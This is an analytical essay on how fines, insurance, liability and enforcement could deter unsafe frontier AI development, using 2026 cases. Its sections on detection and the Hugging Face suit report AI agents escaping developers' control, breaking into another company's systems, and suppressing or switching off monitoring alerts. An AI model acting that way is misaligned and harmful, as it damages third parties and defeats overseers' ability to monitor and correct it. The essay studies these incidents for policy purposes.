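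*To regulate or not* (2019) models such races with evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players copy whichever strategies earn the most. Unsafe players have a chance of being found out at each step, which serves as a simple form of regulation. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, adds punishment and reward to this base model.

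Two developers race through a series of rounds. In each round a safe developer pays a cost and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and advances faster. They divide a small income from their current products according to speed. The first to finish takes a large prize, which they share if they tie. An unsafe winner risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

When unsafe development is 50% faster than safe development, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. If that risk is above 78%, developers choose safety without outside pressure. If it is below 33%, developers as a group gain more from unsafe development, even after allowing for disasters. Between 33% and 78%, they face a dilemma, because the group would do better if everyone were safe, but copying the most successful players leads nearly everyone to be unsafe.

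In this model, a safe developer punishes an unsafe rival by slowing it down rather than fining it, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, and loses some of its own speed in doing so. Han and colleagues find that this reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle range even when punishing slows the safe developer a lot. When both developers lose the same amount of speed, stronger punishment works better. If it stops them both completely, safe behaviour has the evolutionary advantage throughout the middle range.

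Punishment can do harm when it slows the unsafe developer a great deal and sets the safe developer back only a little. Developers who punish then take over even when the risk is low and the group would have gained from faster development. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed does not have that effect, but over most of the middle range of risk it reduces unsafe behaviour no more than punishment does, and often less. They recommend rewards while the level of risk is unknown, and strong sanctions when early evidence shows that it is high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

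The paper only briefly mentions the result that is most useful for setting a fine. Its findings still hold if the state sometimes catches unsafe developers and takes everything they earned in that round. In the main simulations, the prize averages 100 units a round and current products bring in 4, so losing a round's income hardly matters to developers and only speed does. If real developers see their situation that way, a fine based on current revenue will do little, and a release delay will do much more.

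The model is a limited guide because the disaster in it hurts only the developer that took the risk. The range of conditions in which speed counts as best for everyone therefore leaves out harm to the public. Including that harm would presumably shrink the range and reduce the danger of over-regulation. On the other hand, when a state delays an unsafe developer, the safe developer loses nothing. This is close to the case in the model where punishment sets back its target a lot and the punisher very little, and suppresses useful work. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes voluntary commitments as a way to avoid this problem, which somewhat resembles SB 53's penalty for developers that break their own frameworks.

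*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which participants' choices appeared to depend on their opponent's last move and the state of the race. In a simplified model of that game, a strategy of starting safe and then responding to the opponent prevailed only at the highest level of private risk, with a maximum risk of 0.9. Unsafe play prevailed at the low and intermediate levels. A fine is a different deterrent from the private risk in the game, but the result gives no reason to think a modest fine would be enough.

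### Who inside the company pays

Shareholders pay a company's fine, while managers decide whether to skip the test. A founder with a large stake who makes that decision also bears part of the fine, about $25 million of a $2.5 billion fine for someone who owns 1% of the company. But a manager without such a stake can collect a $5 million bonus for launching on time and move to a competitor before the state brings its case, leaving the shareholders to pay.

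Polinsky and Shavell argue that if a company and its employee can divide a penalty between them by contract, it makes no difference which of them the state fines. A company facing the right expected fine will write contracts and supervise its staff to avoid it. The argument fails when the employee could do far more damage than he could pay for, because the company can only penalize him financially and can take no more than his bonus and his job. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a threat of prison may then be useful even if the company could pay the optimal fine.

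A milder measure is to hold back part of a launch bonus until the state can no longer bring a case over that launch. Companies could do this voluntarily, and a regulator could make it a condition of a settlement. It would probably work poorly in an industry where rivals offer to replace any pay a senior researcher forfeits by leaving.

### When a fine becomes a price

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested whether a small fine reduces bad behaviour. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often arrived after closing time and a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks they only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. The six centres dropped the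 fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. They averaged 16 while it was in force and nearly 19 after they abolished it. Over the same periods, the average at the centres without a fine fell from 10 to 9 to 8, so nothing that affected all parents can explain the rise.

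In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe the well-known explanation that the fine turned extra care into a commodity, which parents could buy without feeling that they were imposing on a teacher. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves put more weight on what parents learned from the fine. The contract didn't specify what would happen if parents were late, so a parent might have feared that the centre would exclude the child after several late pick-ups. Once the centre announced a small fine, parents could conclude that this was the worst it would do. This would explain why lateness rose gradually over several weeks, as parents tested the new rule, and stayed high afterwards.

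The information explanation applies to AI more easily than the guilt explanation. A developer that ignores its own safety framework might fear hearings, a ban on government contracts or an order to withdraw the model. If a new statute offers only a $1 million penalty, the developer's lawyers may tell the board that the worst case is now $1 million. Passing the law could then make a breach more likely. A statute can guard against this by stating that payment does not excuse the breach and by keeping stronger measures, such as suspension, available for a company that pays but continues the breach.

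The comparison has limits. The offence was trivial, the offenders were sure that the centre would notice, and the fine was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini find it easy to imagine that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late. Their experiment gives reason to avoid token fines but provides very little evidence about fines that exceed what the offender gains.

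### Taking back the gain and charging by the day

A court can also order a company to hand over the profit it made from a breach, which lawyers call disgorgement. The amount depends on the gain, whatever the company's turnover. But a company that loses only its gain when caught still profits on average. In the example, a 20% chance of handing back $500 million costs the developer $100 million on average, so the amount would have to be multiplied by five to satisfy the condition.

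Disgorgement, which makes a developer hand over the profit from a breach, requires the court to work out which revenue came from the breach. A developer that shipped 30 days early will say that its customers would have signed up a month later anyway, and it may be partly right. If the main gain was a better chance of leading the industry, there may be no profit to hand over yet. Disgorgement seems most useful for setting a minimum fine. Whatever the cap in the statute, the fine should be at least the profit the state can prove.

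Daily penalties grow with the gain, since a developer that keeps an illegal model on sale gains more each day. When a developer openly disobeys an emergency order, detection is almost certain, so the penalty only has to exceed the daily gain. If that gain is $16.7 million, as in the example, the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day would be just enough, provided that the chance of payment is above 83%. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million would be too little, although that bill adds criminal liability for wilful violations. Daily penalties are much less adequate for breaches that a developer can hide. At $1 million a day, the penalty would take almost seven years to reach $2.5 billion.

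Daily penalties can discourage companies from reporting their own violations. Polinsky and Shavell's rule is meant to avoid this by setting the fine for a company that reports itself slightly below the penalty it could expect for staying silent. If a developer faces a $300 million fine for a hidden incident and has a 20% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is $60 million, so a $59 million fine should persuade it to report. Deterrence stays almost the same, the state saves the cost of an investigation, and it learns about the incident while there may still be time to limit the damage. The rule works only if the state and the developer make similar estimates of the chance of being caught.

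### Insurance and strict liability

Fines can't cover losses larger than the developer can pay. Some proposals therefore bring in an insurer, whose money is also at stake, to cover damages owed to victims. The policy should not cover fines, because a company that can insure against its fines has less reason to avoid them.

Companies with few assets will tend to buy too little insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a full $100,000 loss spends 70% of his premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else. So the law may have to make insurance compulsory.

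*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows how requiring insurance could make people bear more of the expected cost of the harm they cause. Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he faces an expected loss of $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover at a fair price, he pays a premium of $5,000, which is much closer to the $10,000 of harm he causes on average. He also has more reason to be careful, because reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point would save him $500 in premium, compared with $100 in expected loss if he were uninsured.

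The second effect depends on the insurer seeing how careful the insured party is. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the insured party does, and insurance generally makes them less careful. In that case, Shavell finds, compulsory insurance may work less well than requiring a minimum amount of assets to engage in the activity. This requirement keeps out some people whose work would have been worth the risk, so the best minimum is lower than the full possible harm. In AI, it would shut out start-ups but not affect the present leaders.

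Insurers may not be able to judge the safety of a frontier model. Trout collects cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and paid for research, and others in which they cut prices to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. He concludes that a broad insurance mandate would be a mistake and favours one that covers only catastrophic risks. It would bring the few major developers together under a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and forbid any developer from meeting the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety, but it would also give them a shared interest in lenient inspections. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

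An insurer also needs to know when a company would be liable. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill from an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that publishes its weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving its model or versions others derive from it.

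The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only the laboratory has access to the evidence. Polinsky and Shavell add that negligence requires a court to decide what proper care would have been, a standard that hardly exists yet for frontier models. They also note that a company that pays for all its accidents will consider how much of a dangerous activity to do, whereas one that only has to meet a standard of care will do too much of it.

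Shavell found that a company with too few assets to cover the harm it might cause, as could happen in a catastrophe, may take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Proper precautions free it from liability under negligence, but under strict liability they only reduce the chance of an accident that would bankrupt it, so it gains less from taking them. A strict-liability law without compulsory insurance or an asset requirement could therefore give the developers least able to pay the weakest incentive to take care.

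### Fines too large to impose

Many people would find a fine of $2.5 billion absurd for skipping one test when nobody was hurt, but the simplest economic theory recommends such fines. Inspectors are expensive and large fines cost little to impose, so the state should raise F and save money by lowering p. Becker observed that English-speaking countries tended towards this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they caught few offenders but severely punished those they convicted. One difficulty, he noted, is that judges or juries may refuse to convict when they think the punishment is too harsh.

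If that happens, p falls as F rises, and the expected penalty can shrink. If a court would impose a $600 million fine in 20% of cases, the expected penalty is $120 million. If it would impose a $2.5 billion fine in only 4% of cases, the expected penalty is $100 million. A government may also hesitate, especially if it buys the developer's models or regards the company as a national asset. Bankrupting a developer would leave a dangerous model with an organisation that could no longer pay its security staff.

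Polinsky and Shavell accept that people want penalties to match how serious the act was, and that a fine on a company often hurts shareholders and customers who aren't responsible. A regulator that catches one offender in five may multiply the fine by five to compensate, but this raises a question of fairness because the company it catches also pays for the four that escaped.

Comparing these amounts with the company's income partly answers the objection. At Anthropic's October run rate, $2.5 billion is about 11 days' revenue. A cap set as a percentage of revenue accounts for this better than a fixed sum, and it protects small developers from fines designed for large ones. A legislature could also reserve the highest percentages for deliberate concealment, where the multiplier is easier to justify because the offender caused the low chance of detection.

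The other option is to catch more offenders. If offenders had an 80% chance of being caught and made to pay, the fine needed in the example would fall from $2.5 billion to $625 million, a little over 3% of the developer's $20 billion turnover. The EU's existing percentage would then be almost enough for that developer, but California's $1 million would be too little even if the state caught every breach.

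## Detecting a breach and bringing a case

A developer pays a fine only if a regulator learns of the breach, decides to pursue it, proves it and wins any appeal. The chances of these four steps multiply, so payment can be unlikely even when each step is likely to succeed. If each has a 70% chance, the developer pays only 24% of the time.

The first cases against frontier developers began in 2026. By early December none had led to a known penalty under a frontier-AI law, but they give some idea of which steps are fast and which are slow.

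### How regulators find out

The easiest way for a regulator to learn of a breach is from the developer. SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports cover only incidents that the developer has noticed and that meet the law's definition.

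In the best-known incident of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems in July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Even then, California's rule on loss of control probably didn't require a report, because nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI has since told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

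A developer's own records may also be incomplete, so even one that answers an investigator honestly may hand over logs that omit the worst episodes. California claims that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the research organisation METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions in prompts to restrain them.

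Employees can fill some of these gaps and explain what managers knew, which logs rarely record. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious catastrophic danger to the Attorney General. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 offers no reward for reporting. If it paid whistleblowers 30% of a $1 million fine, they would receive $300,000, which may be less than a senior researcher would lose in unvested shares by leaving.

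Outside watchdogs compare what a developer promised with what it published. They work fast and cost the state nothing, but they can't demand documents. Regulators can, but they usually need grounds for suspicion first. An auditor examines internal records on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires such audits.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

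OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. In the model's system card (its safety report), OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI had promised in the framework not to release a high-risk model before putting safeguards in place.

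Five days later the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking that promise and therefore violating SB 53. According to Fortune, the group argued that a high cybersecurity rating triggers special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, which it said requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy means the ability to work independently for long periods, as Fortune explained in July when the Hugging Face incident revived the question. OpenAI did, however, call the framework's wording "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

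That admission would make a case harder for both sides. Courts often interpret an unclear document against whoever wrote it, which favours the state, but they also tend to interpret penalty statutes narrowly, which favours OpenAI. The clarification is weak evidence of what the framework meant, because OpenAI published it with the model whose release was in dispute. Emails from before the launch would be much better evidence, but the Midas Project has no way to get them. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would still have to argue about how autonomous the model was.

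In September the Midas Project made a second, simpler set of allegations. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, as SB 53 requires. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and to give it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that the company has broken SB 53 at least three times this year.

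OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for loss of control, so the evaluations can't have covered all four risks.

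These allegations would be easier to prove than February's, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. OpenAI might say that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them, but SB 53 requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework. A subpoena could establish whether OpenAI made a loss-of-control assessment. If it did, the breach is probably a missing summary, but if it didn't, it released three models without an assessment it had committed to make, which a court could treat as much more serious.

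Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project can't take either complaint to court itself. Ten months after GPT-5.3-Codex was released, no known penalty had followed. Public detection took five days and cost the state nothing, so the chance of a penalty for this kind of breach depends almost entirely on whether the Attorney General decides to sue.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face incident

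OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. By 4 August, two weeks later, a group of 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's had told the company to preserve all material related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter takes almost no effort to send, and it makes it legally dangerous for a company to delete any of that material afterwards.

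California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena around the end of that month. When he announced the subpoena, he said his office was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with state law. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he had said in September that the office was examining Anthropic too.

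On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The caption does not cite SB 53, but that law could still enter the case, because a plaintiff can show that a practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law by proving that it broke another statute.

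Bonta had good reasons to rely on the older laws. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, and he wants a judge to change how OpenAI works. SB 53 also concerns catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that the attack fell far below the law's threshold for it. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. Some of the allegations would still fit an SB 53 case well, especially the claim that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies.

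To win on deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that the company intended to mislead anyone. OpenAI gave assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that it failed to notice, or act on, signs that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack. On nuisance, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could cause to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its benefit to society, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A judge would have to weigh future risks to decide that claim, which gives OpenAI more room to dispute it.

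The more than 80 losses of control will probably be central to the case, but the number is easy to misread. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK notes that these are incidents OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The state says it can't tell, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

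The suit is partly a way to get that information. If a company resists an investigative subpoena, the state may have to ask a court to enforce it, one dispute at a time. In a lawsuit, the state can question employees under oath and demand internal documents, and a judge can punish the company for refusing. Bonta therefore sued before he knew the full extent of what he was alleging. If the documents are harmless, he will have a weak and heavily publicized case.

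Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. The state also wants the company to surrender profits from the alleged misconduct, return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would total $400,000. If it instead counted each reader of a misleading statement as a violation, a million readers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. The fine therefore depends mostly on what the judge counts as a violation, and an order to change testing practices may matter more than the fine.

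OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

His point about other laboratories may help OpenAI with the nuisance claim, since a judge may hesitate to condemn a practice the whole industry shares. It does little against the deception claim, because a company that knows nobody can reliably contain these models has less excuse for telling the public that its own are under strict control. The argument also supports the state's view that the attack was foreseeable.

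No court has ruled on any of this.

### The European requests and the dispute over models under test

In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models had reached the internet and breached other organisations. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models attacked three organisations during testing. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

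The AI Act gives these requests more force than California's subpoena has had so far, because the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer without proving that the testing was unsafe. A developer that gave the Commission the kind of answers Bonta describes would therefore take a larger financial risk.

A fine for the incidents themselves would depend on whether the Act covers models under test. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that this exemption covers what they were doing. The Commission can reply that the Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers risks from development as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources take the second view and say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

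If the exclusion takes priority, a provider could ignore a danger in its own laboratory until it released the model, and the duty to assess risks from development would have very little effect. But giving the duty priority would mean the exclusion protects much less research than it seems to, at least for the most capable models. A court could reconcile them by leaving individual experiments alone while requiring a provider to have a sound process for managing their risks. The Commission could then ask why OpenAI's safeguards failed without having to approve each test.

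The exclusion also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. Agents that break into another company's live systems are acting in the real world, but their developers will say that the exception covers only deliberate trials and that they never planned one.

The Commission may have a stronger case over one of the models, GPT-5.6. Engadget reports that OpenAI used both GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model in the test. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, so it would struggle to describe that model as purely a research project. It could still argue that it was testing an experimental version that its customers didn't have.

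The companies have another defence, based on timing. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties on model providers began in August 2025, but Article 101, which allows the fines, did not apply until 2 August 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the fines applied. The Commission could avoid the problem by focusing on failures that continued after 2 August, or on how the companies answered its October requests.

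### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, is conducting an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry, Reuters reported on 30 September in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

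If the FTC relies on its general power against unfair and deceptive practices, it would face much the same questions as Bonta about what OpenAI told the public. It normally cannot fine a company for a first breach of that ban. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company then violates the order, so a fine could be years away. But the FTC has the advantage of reach across the industry, so OpenAI could hardly complain of being singled out.

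### From the incident to a sanction

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. The table shows the time elapsed since the attack ended and includes OpenAI's next major release for comparison.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident | 8 |
| By 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general demand that OpenAI preserve evidence | 22 |
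| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 52 |
| September | California announces its investigation | 50 to 79 |
| About 1 October | California serves its subpoena | About 80 |
| October | The European Commission requests information | 80 to 110 |
| 16 November | California sues | 126 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings | 144 |

Four months from an incident to a state lawsuit is quick for litigation and probably close to the best a regulator can do. The state had unusual help, because the victim noticed the attack and the developer admitted it. But the median lead for a frontier model has been about seven weeks, so 126 days is long enough for the leading model to change two or three times. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before California had served its subpoena. It cancelled a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after that release.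 The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, took this as a sign that the release cycle had become too fast.

The remaining steps will take longer. In California the parties have to exchange evidence, argue about which claims can go forward, and try the case or settle it. The Commission still has to open proceedings and reach a decision, which the companies can appeal. If a final judgment in either place took three years, the lead would change about 22 times at the recent pace.

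The delay weakens some sanctions more than others. A court can still fine a developer in 2029 for a test it skipped in 2026. An order to carry out the missing test would be nearly useless by then, because few people would still use the model. An order about the company's general practices, such as the monitoring that Bonta wants, stays useful longer because it applies to future models. A judge can also grant a preliminary injunction before trial if the state shows that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm.

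### What low detection and delay do to the penalty

The cases suggest that enforcement can fail at different stages for different breaches. Everyone can see a missing risk tier, but the state may not pursue it. A skipped internal test might lead to a strong case, but only if the state learned of it. The probabilities in the next table are invented to illustrate this, and they combine trial and appeal into one chance of winning.

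| Breach | State learns of it | State pursues it | State wins | Overall chance | Fine needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing public assessment | 95% | 20% | 70% | 13% | 7.5 |
| Hidden failure, no audit | 10% | 60% | 70% | 4% | 24 |
| Hidden failure, yearly audit | 60% | 60% | 70% | 25% | 4 |

With these numbers, an audit reduces the fine needed to deter a hidden breach worth $500 million from about $12 billion to $2 billion. It makes almost no difference for the missing assessment, which is already easy to detect. More lawyers in the Attorney General's office would help more in that case. If the state pursued 80% of such cases, the overall chance of a penalty would be 53%, and a fine of about twice the gain would be enough to deter the breach.

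Delay raises the fine needed to deter a breach, by about a third for a three-year wait at a 10% discount rate. A legislature could cancel this effect by requiring interest on the fine from the date of the breach, which would also remove a developer's financial reason to drag out the case.

An audit will help this much only if the auditor can find the breach. If a developer made no promise in its framework about how it isolates models during testing, a competent Illinois auditor could miss the conditions that led to the Hugging Face incident. The developer will also pay the auditor, who may want to be hired again. And if audits are annual, the auditor may find a breach eleven months after it happened, when the developer could already have replaced the model several times.

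Better records would make audits more useful. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models under training or evaluation for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Such a duty would cover the Hugging Face incident and give auditors records to inspect. Failing to monitor would also be a breach in itself, so a developer could no longer benefit from not knowing what its agents had done. The state would still need access to the records, and someone would have to check that the agents had not tampered with them.

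A limitation period is a deadline after which a regulator can no longer impose a fine, so a developer can escape a fine if its breach stays hidden long enough. The EU has drafted rules to set these periods for cases against model providers. If a hidden breach had a 10% chance of coming to light each year, the European Commission would learn of about 41% of such breaches in time under a five-year limit counted from the breach, and about 65% under a ten-year limit. The longest period isn't automatically the best, because a deadline also gives officials a reason to act quickly and lets developers stop worrying about very old conduct.

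When a limitation period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. If it starts on the day of the breach, a developer can avoid liability by hiding the evidence until the period expires. If it starts when the breach ends, a developer that never carries out a required assessment remains liable, provided that the courts treat the omission as continuing. Rules can also restart the period whenever the regulator takes a formal step, such as requesting information. Without such a rule, a developer gains from answering slowly.

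California may have a shorter deadline. Its Code of Civil Procedure generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty, compared with four years for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. If the one-year limit applies to SB 53 and started running when GPT-5.3-Codex was released, Attorney General Rob Bonta has until early February 2027 to seek a penalty over that model.

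## Checking whether fines change conduct

Nobody can yet measure how fines under frontier-AI laws affect conduct, because no developer is known to have paid one. In other industries, the best study found that small fines sharply reduced violations at American paper mills, but reviews that combine many studies find weak or inconsistent effects. AI companies have changed their conduct several times since 2023, usually before anyone had fined them.

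### What would count as evidence

If a court fines a developer for skipping a safety test and the developer then tests its next model thoroughly, the fine may have caused the change, but so might a worried customer, a new head of safety or a bill in Congress. To tell these causes apart, a researcher needs to know how similar developers that were not fined behaved over the same months.

Comparing a fined developer with one that was not fined can mislead, because developers watch one another. If a fine on OpenAI made Google more careful too, both would improve by about the same amount, and a researcher comparing them would wrongly conclude that the fine had no effect. Using developers in another country as the comparison doesn't solve this, because the large developers all sell in the same markets under the same laws.

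The researcher has to measure safety practice as well as documents. After a fine, a developer may appoint a compliance officer and publish longer reports while testing its models exactly as before. Better measures would be the number of days outsiders spend testing each model, or the number of times agents get out of a test environment per thousand runs. OpenAI has given a figure of this kind, admitting that it lost control of agents more than 80 times, but the figure will be little use for comparison until other developers count in the same way and disclose how many tests they ran.

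When a company changes its conduct after a fine, it is hard to tell whether the money or the damage to its reputation caused the change, because a fine usually comes with bad publicity. If publicity is the main cause, a state could just publish its findings and avoid years of litigation over the amount of a fine. If the money is the main cause, the $1 million limits in the American state laws are a serious weakness.

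### Fines on American paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied how fines related to later pollution at 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States. Each mill had a permit limiting two common pollutants in its wastewater, and had to report its discharges every month. The records from 1988 to 1996 include 423 violations but only 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000.

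Shimshack and Ward estimated the chance that a mill would exceed a limit in a given month, allowing for its size, its past emissions, the season, local unemployment and lasting differences between states. They then compared the violation rates their model predicted with and without each fine. In the year after a fine, statewide violations fell by about two-thirds. They estimated a 27% fall in the second year but could not rule out that the effect had disappeared by then.

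Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had. Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that managers are unsure how tough their regulator is, and they learn from a neighbour's fine that it is willing to act.

Whether a mill was fined mattered more than the size of the fine. A fine 1% larger reduced violations by 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7%. Formal orders and notices without a monetary penalty had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but much less than an extra fine did. Fines made mills less likely to exceed their limits but did not change how far they went over when they did.

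This study meets the tests above better than most. It measures pollution instead of paperwork, and it compares states and years with and without fines. But a fine often follows a bad spell, after which violations might have fallen anyway. That probably explains little here, because bad spells faded within about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. Another explanation is harder to rule out: an agency that starts fining may also become stricter informally, through phone calls and meetings, and the mills may respond to all of it.

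The mills also measured their own pollution, so managers who feared a fine could have falsified their reports. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations in months when an inspector was present, including after a fine, and found no significant difference. Mill employees could go to prison for false reporting, but SB 53 has no such penalty. AI regulators could run a similar check by comparing a developer's incident counts in months with and without outside evaluators on site.

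The small number of frontier developers is less of an obstacle than the difference in what a company gains from a breach. The average regulator in the study oversaw only about nine of these mills, and AI executives surely follow their rivals' legal troubles as closely as mill managers do. But a mill that exceeded its limit only saved some maintenance or produced more, and in an average month nearly 98% of mills were already complying. A developer that skips a test may gain weeks in a race worth billions.

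Even a small first fine under SB 53 could therefore prompt every developer to file its reports on time for about a year, but I would not expect the fine to delay a launch.

A small fine could also backfire by reassuring developers that had feared something worse, as may have happened with parents at the Israeli day-care centres. The mills seem to have expected no penalty, since regulators imposed about one fine for every 18 violations. The effect of a first fine on AI developers will therefore depend on what they expect now. A developer that thinks the Attorney General will never enforce SB 53 would take a $1 million fine as a warning, but one that fears an order to stop testing would be relieved.

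### What reviews of corporate crime find

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviews research on many industries for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policies. The researchers searched 41 databases and other sources in 2012 and found 265 eligible studies, on offences including pollution, price-fixing and workplace safety breaches. They averaged the effects of similar measures.

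The table gives their results for studies that compared companies at one point in time. A positive correlation means companies facing more of the measure offended less. The p-value is the chance of an average at least this far from zero if the measure had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What companies faced | Number of effects averaged | Average correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
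| Punitive sanctions, such as fines | 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| Several kinds of measure together | 6 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

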